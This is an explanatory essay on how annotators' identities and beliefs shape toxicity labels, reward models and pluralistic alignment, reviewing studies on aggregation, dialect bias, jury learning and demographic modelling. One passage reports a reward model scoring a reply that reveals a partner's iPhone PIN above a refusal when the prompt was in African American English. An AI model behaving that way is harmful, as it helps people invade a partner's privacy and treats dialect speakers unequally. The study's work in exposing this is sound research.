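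Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied the effects of differences among the people giving feedback. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot replies for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. This gave 27,375 ratings, 5,475 of them on toxicity. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training. For some replies, the researchers had told the model to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as a Republican voter.

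The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women (an odds ratio of 0.821). The paper describes this as men rating the replies 18% less toxic, but an 18% reduction in odds is not the same as an 18% lower score. Political leaning and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. The odds ratio was 0.94 for conservatives compared with liberals and 1.02 for Black participants compared with white ones, where 1 means no difference. These two findings do not conflict with the 2022 results for anti-Black posts, because the replies were about gender and Ali and colleagues did not measure beliefs about racism.

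They then fine-tuned seven small language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced replies that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' feedback led to scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' feedback led to scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. Each time, the group that had judged the original replies more severely produced the better-scoring models. The researchers did not train models on the toxicity ratings of different political or ethnic groups, so the experiment can't show whether those would have made a difference.

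The scores came from GPT-4o-mini. They matched the judgments of two human experts 85% of the time, but this was checked on only 50 replies. "Less toxic" therefore means rated less toxic by one AI model, whose scores may reflect some groups' views more than others'.

Ali and colleagues found that how they combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They fine-tuned models on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning. On average, about three people had rated each reply.

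| Version of the data | What the model learned from | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| Random choice | One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that keeping it makes models safer. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the versions of the training data differed in size. Keeping every rating gave the model up to 5,475 labels, while taking a majority vote left 1,761, one per reply. Requiring full consensus left far fewer still, because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

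Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping everything. A likelier reason is that majority voting works badly with three people and five possible answers. If they answer 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and the tie-break picks one of the three at random. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than random choice. The average, 3, reflects all three answers. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes in very small panels, but weaker evidence that training a model on the disagreement itself helps.

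The rating scale and the training method also affected how much toxicity fell. Training the chatbot on five-point ratings lowered its toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the ratings were reduced to two categories. When training aimed for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, adjusting the chatbot directly lowered toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method lowered it by 0.020.

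### Reward models and dialect

The reward models that many developers use may also handle AAE badly. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues, including Maarten Sap, tested 17 of them. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to translate the prompts and replies into AAE. Accuracy, meaning how often a model gave the better reply the higher score, fell in all 17 models on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The fall was statistically significant in 12.

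One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored the reply that refused higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored the reply that gave a PIN higher when the prompt was in African American English.

The evidence that reward models give lower scores to the dialect itself is less consistent. All 17 scored the original replies higher than the machine-translated ones, but stilted translation could account for some of that. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. On these pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Many of the differences were tiny. This test is also flawed, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score replies to a prompt.

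When the prompt was in African American English (AAE), every reward model scored a reply in mainstream English above one in AAE. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. They might not mind, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that did not.

These results do not show that annotators' prejudices passed into the reward models, as the 2022 findings might suggest. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models, and a model tends to do worse on kinds of text it has rarely seen, even if no annotator was prejudiced. Little public information exists about who the annotators were or what they believed. A direct test would train otherwise identical reward models on the judgments of people with high and low racist-beliefs scores,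 then compare how the models score AAE and anti-Black text. Pofcher and colleagues made that kind of comparison for political party, and Ali and colleagues for gender, politics and ethnicity, but neither measured the annotators' attitudes.

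## Whose judgment should a toxicity label carry?

Suppose that 30% of the people in group A would flag a certain post as toxic, and 90% of the people in group B. If B makes up 20% of the annotator pool, a randomly chosen annotator flags the post 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9). If B makes up half the pool, the figure is 60%. When three annotators vote, the chance that at least two of them flag the post is

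3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the chance that any one of them does. This comes to 38% for the first pool and 65% for the second. The likelier label changes from "not toxic" to "toxic", though nobody has changed their mind.

Hiring more annotators would not help. With 101 of them, a majority would flag the post about 5% of the time in the first pool and 98% of the time in the second. The label would look more reliable, but it would depend even more on whom the researchers had recruited. Averaging the votes loses less information, and it worked better than majority voting in Ali and colleagues' chatbot experiment. But the average still moves from 42% in the first pool to 60% in the second, so whoever assembles the pool decides, intentionally or not, how much each group counts.

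### Write down a rule

One way to make labels depend less on who the annotators are is to stop asking for their opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* distinguishes descriptive labelling, which invites those opinions, from prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a definition someone else wrote. Many datasets do neither consistently, so their labels don't represent either the range of annotators' beliefs or a single definition.

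Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators judge whether the same 200 tweets were hateful. They measured agreement within each group using Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. Agreement was low (0.20) in the group asked whether they "personally" felt a tweet was hateful, and far higher (0.78) in the group that followed detailed guidelines. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, agreed no more than the first (0.15).

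This may help explain why, as Sap and colleagues point out, some datasets show bias against African American English (AAE) even though their annotators had definitions to follow. Founta's workers, for example, may have read the definitions but still used their own judgment.

Even detailed guidelines only move the choice of what counts as toxic from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines. A kappa of 0.78 means that annotators applied a rule consistently, which they could also do with a bad rule. If the rule counts every slur as hateful, careful annotators will all flag a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. But outsiders can read and dispute a published rule, which they can't do with the unrecorded opinions of anonymous crowdworkers.

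Moderation models that are given a written policy, such as Llama Guard, take this approach further. The operator can change the rule by editing a document, without paying for new labels. But the model still has to interpret vague words such as "demeaning", and a good test score does not prove that it does so as the operator would. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on decisions under organisations' policies. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy although they differed widely in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. Such models could agree on familiar cases but disagree on a new kind of post.

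### Ask the people targeted

A platform could instead leave the judgment to the people a post is about. They bear the harm if it stays up, and they may recognise insults or in-jokes that outsiders miss.

*ModelCitizens* compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders, using posts about eight groups that often face online hate in the United States. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so relying on members' ratings would often mean flagging fewer posts.

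The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret because each panel had only three annotators. If every annotator had a 25% chance of flagging a post, whatever their group, two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 26% of the time. The direction of the differences is better evidence, since members' and outsiders' ratings differed significantly. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. Outsiders had to guess how other people would react, and questions of that kind drew more "offensive" answers in the 2019 dialect experiment. The posts were also machine-written, so posts written by people might produce a different pattern.

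A post's target is not always clear. One post in the dataset tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. The researchers classed it as a post about Muslims, which makes a Muslim man an insider and a non-Muslim woman an outsider. An everyday remark in AAE has no target, and a wrong label harms the remark's author. Members of a group also don't all agree, so three of them can't represent the rest.

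### Keep the disagreement

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping every annotator's ratings and letting the moderator choose openly whose views to use. Its model was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model learns a numerical profile of each annotator and of the groups they belong to, and combines these with the text to predict how that person would rate a new comment. The moderator then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of the 100 averages.

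On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 on average, and the jury model's were off by 0.61. The improvement was especially large for Black annotators, for whom the average prediction error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The researchers also asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. Their share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that of the original pool, and they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of those changes may be due to the better model rather than the choice of jurors, because Gordon and colleagues did not compare the moderators' juries with a jury drawn in the pool's own proportions. As one would hope, pairs of annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose decisions changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

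Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator who seats racist jurors gets a racist model, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let people challenge it. Another problem is that the moderators filled seats by race, gender and politics, although beliefs about racism track ratings of anti-Black posts more closely than any of these. Six of the 16 moderators expected their juries to flag more comments, but the *ModelCitizens* results suggest that adding members of targeted groups could lead juries to flag fewer.

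Keeping all the ratings also keeps the mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time. A model trained on one person's ratings may therefore learn some of that person's mistakes.

### Pluralistic alignment

Chatbots raise the same problem for a much wider range of questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could represent people with differing values. It names one after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The table applies each way to the post from study 1 that asks why there is no white history month, assuming 42% of the population would flag it.

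| Form | What the model does with the post | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: present all reasonable answers | Explains that some readers see a sneer at Black History Month and others a sincere question about equal treatment | Someone must decide which readings are reasonable; including a weak one creates false balance |
| Steerable: adopt a chosen perspective | Judges the post by a particular platform's policy, or as a particular group would | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow; broad ones invite stereotypes |
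| Distributional: match a population | Flags the post in 42% of runs | Someone must choose the population; harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

A moderator has to either keep the post or remove it, and can't decide which from a list of views or a 42% chance alone. Applying distributional pluralism literally would mean removing 42 of 100 identical posts and leaving the other 58 up. Sorensen and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Its estimate is still useful to a moderator, who must then decide what share of people must object for a post to be removed.

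Steering looks more practical because it yields one answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering includes personalisation. Each user could then have a filter that matches their own taste, which avoids imposing one standard on everyone but can't protect people from what others read about them. If someone filters a racist rumour about themselves out of their own feed, other users can still read it.

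The usual training methods may also make models less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers to survey questions with that of Americans' answers, using a distance measure on which 0 means the two are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after, and most other models they tested showed similar increases. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several defensible views. Earlier work had combined several models to do this.

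Even after choosing a jury, an operator has to choose how to combine its members' preferences. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of formulas for this:

w = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here n is the number of jurors, uᵢ is how good an outcome is for juror i, and a higher α gives more weight to those who fare worst. (The case α = 1 needs a separate formula.) The choice of α can change the verdict even when the jurors and their preferences stay the same. Suppose keeping a post is worth 0.9 to two jurors and 0.1 to a third, whom it insults, while removing it is worth 0.5 to all three. With α = 0, the formula is a plain average, and keeping the post wins by 0.63 to 0.5. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off juror counts, and removal wins by 0.5 to 0.1.

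### Do group traits stand in for people?

Many of these proposals rely on knowing how a group would judge a post. At best, operators usually know annotators' demographics, such as race, gender and age. Inferring one person's views from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and several studies have tested how badly it distorts models' predictions.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 ratings from 5,002 people, part of the dataset behind jury learning. They added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model that already had one for each annotator. This brought no significant improvement, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well. The jury learning results fit this pattern. A version given only annotators' groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding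 information about individual annotators lowered it to 0.61.

Those experiments covered only annotators whose past ratings the model had seen. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested new annotators, for whom group traits should be most useful. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five datasets with 147,297 ratings in all. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for annotators the model had seen, though adding an ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the traits made almost no difference. The traits had helped mostly with people whose combination of traits was unique. If the data contain only one Asian woman in her early forties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would.

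Measuring more traits does not solve the problem. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were. Their demographics and psychological traits, including moral values and empathy, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were also considered. This does not contradict the stronger associations for anti-Black posts, because the study did not measure beliefs about racism and most of the prompts had nothing to do with racism.

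Group traits can be more useful for predicting averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the post + shift for the person's group + personal residue

Across three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same post, and in two of them the maximum was below 3%. Almost all the remaining variation is residual, which includes personal taste, mood and any belief that an annotator's group does not predict.

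Averaging a group's ratings shrinks the residue but not the group's shift, because all the members share the shift. If each person's residue has variance σ² and the residues are independent, the sum of n of them has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical size of the average residue is the square root of this variance, σ/√n. Suppose a group's shift is 0.1 and one person's residue is typically 0.5. The shift can't be detected in a single rating, but across 100 members the average residue is typically only about 0.05.

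Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When they told models an annotator's traits and had the models reason about how those traits might matter, accuracy in predicting individuals' ratings hardly changed (58.7% without the traits and 58.8% with them). But the squared error in predicting the whole population's average rating of a post fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

That fall may exaggerate how much the models have learned about groups. A model given only the post tends to give the same yes or no for every annotator, so its average is close to 0 or 1. Varied profiles produce varied answers, whose average lies in between. That average would fit a divided population better even if the profiles were wrong. Accuracy at predicting whether most people found a post offensive rose only from 67.3% to 69.0%.

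The formula also assumes that residues average out to zero. They won't if recruitment attracts people who share an outlook, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same slant.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can make its ratings match that group's less well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models. Those trained to follow instructions matched Black annotators' offensiveness ratings less well when told to judge as a Black annotator than without that instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that these groups take offence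 easily. The true gap for Black annotators is uncertain, because the human ratings come from the 262-person dataset in which Maurer and colleagues could not confirm a race effect.

### Does prejudice get a vote?

Any method that counts everyone's views also counts prejudiced ones. Suppose group A in the opening example is lenient because its members believe that discrimination has ended. A representative pool gives their votes full weight, and a minority that the post insults is likely to be outvoted. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting models to reasonable answers, but unless someone adds a further restriction, their definition includes any answer that a significant share of the population supports, even a prejudiced one. Technical measures of fairness don't resolve this either. Xu and Jurgens found that they mostly describe how well a model predicts each group, not whose view should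 prevail.

Sap and colleagues urge developers to build technology that shifts power "to the targets of oppression", and they support regulating online platforms and toxicity detection. For anti-Black posts, they want dataset creators to take annotators' ideology into account. For posts in AAE, they suggest recruiting speakers of the dialect or people who know that it isn't toxic in itself. They also recommend that researchers publish annotators' attitudes and demographics with each dataset, and model the spread of ratings instead of a majority vote. They would most like to see systems that explain to human moderators what prejudice a post implies, instead of giving an unexplained score.

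Sap and colleagues call toxicity subjective, but they also write of an "accurate estimation" of anti-Black language and an "over-estimation" of AAE, which implies that some ratings are wrong. If so, the reason to discount those ratings is that they are mistaken, which doesn't follow from toxicity being subjective.

A supporter of viewpoint neutrality would object that a platform serving people of all politics should not choose its annotators by their beliefs. Scores on the racist-beliefs scale rise with conservatism, so excluding high scorers would disproportionately exclude conservatives. Some items on the scale are also positions in ordinary political debate. A platform that screens out one set of beliefs today could screen out another after a change of owner or government. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake,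 and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

These are good reasons to distrust secret or partisan screening, but no pool of annotators is neutral. Even giving every annotator one vote favours large groups over the small ones that hateful posts often target. A dataset can record what everyone thinks, including people with prejudiced views, without the platform giving all of them equal weight when it decides what to remove. The neutrality argument is strongest against this weighting, so a platform should at least publish its weights and the reasons for them.

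Excluding annotators for not knowing a dialect is easier to defend than excluding them for their beliefs. Whether an everyday remark in AAE is hostile depends largely on what its words mean, so a platform can require annotators to know the dialect without asking about their politics. But testing annotators' knowledge won't settle whether the question about white history month is racist, because people who understand every word of it still disagree.
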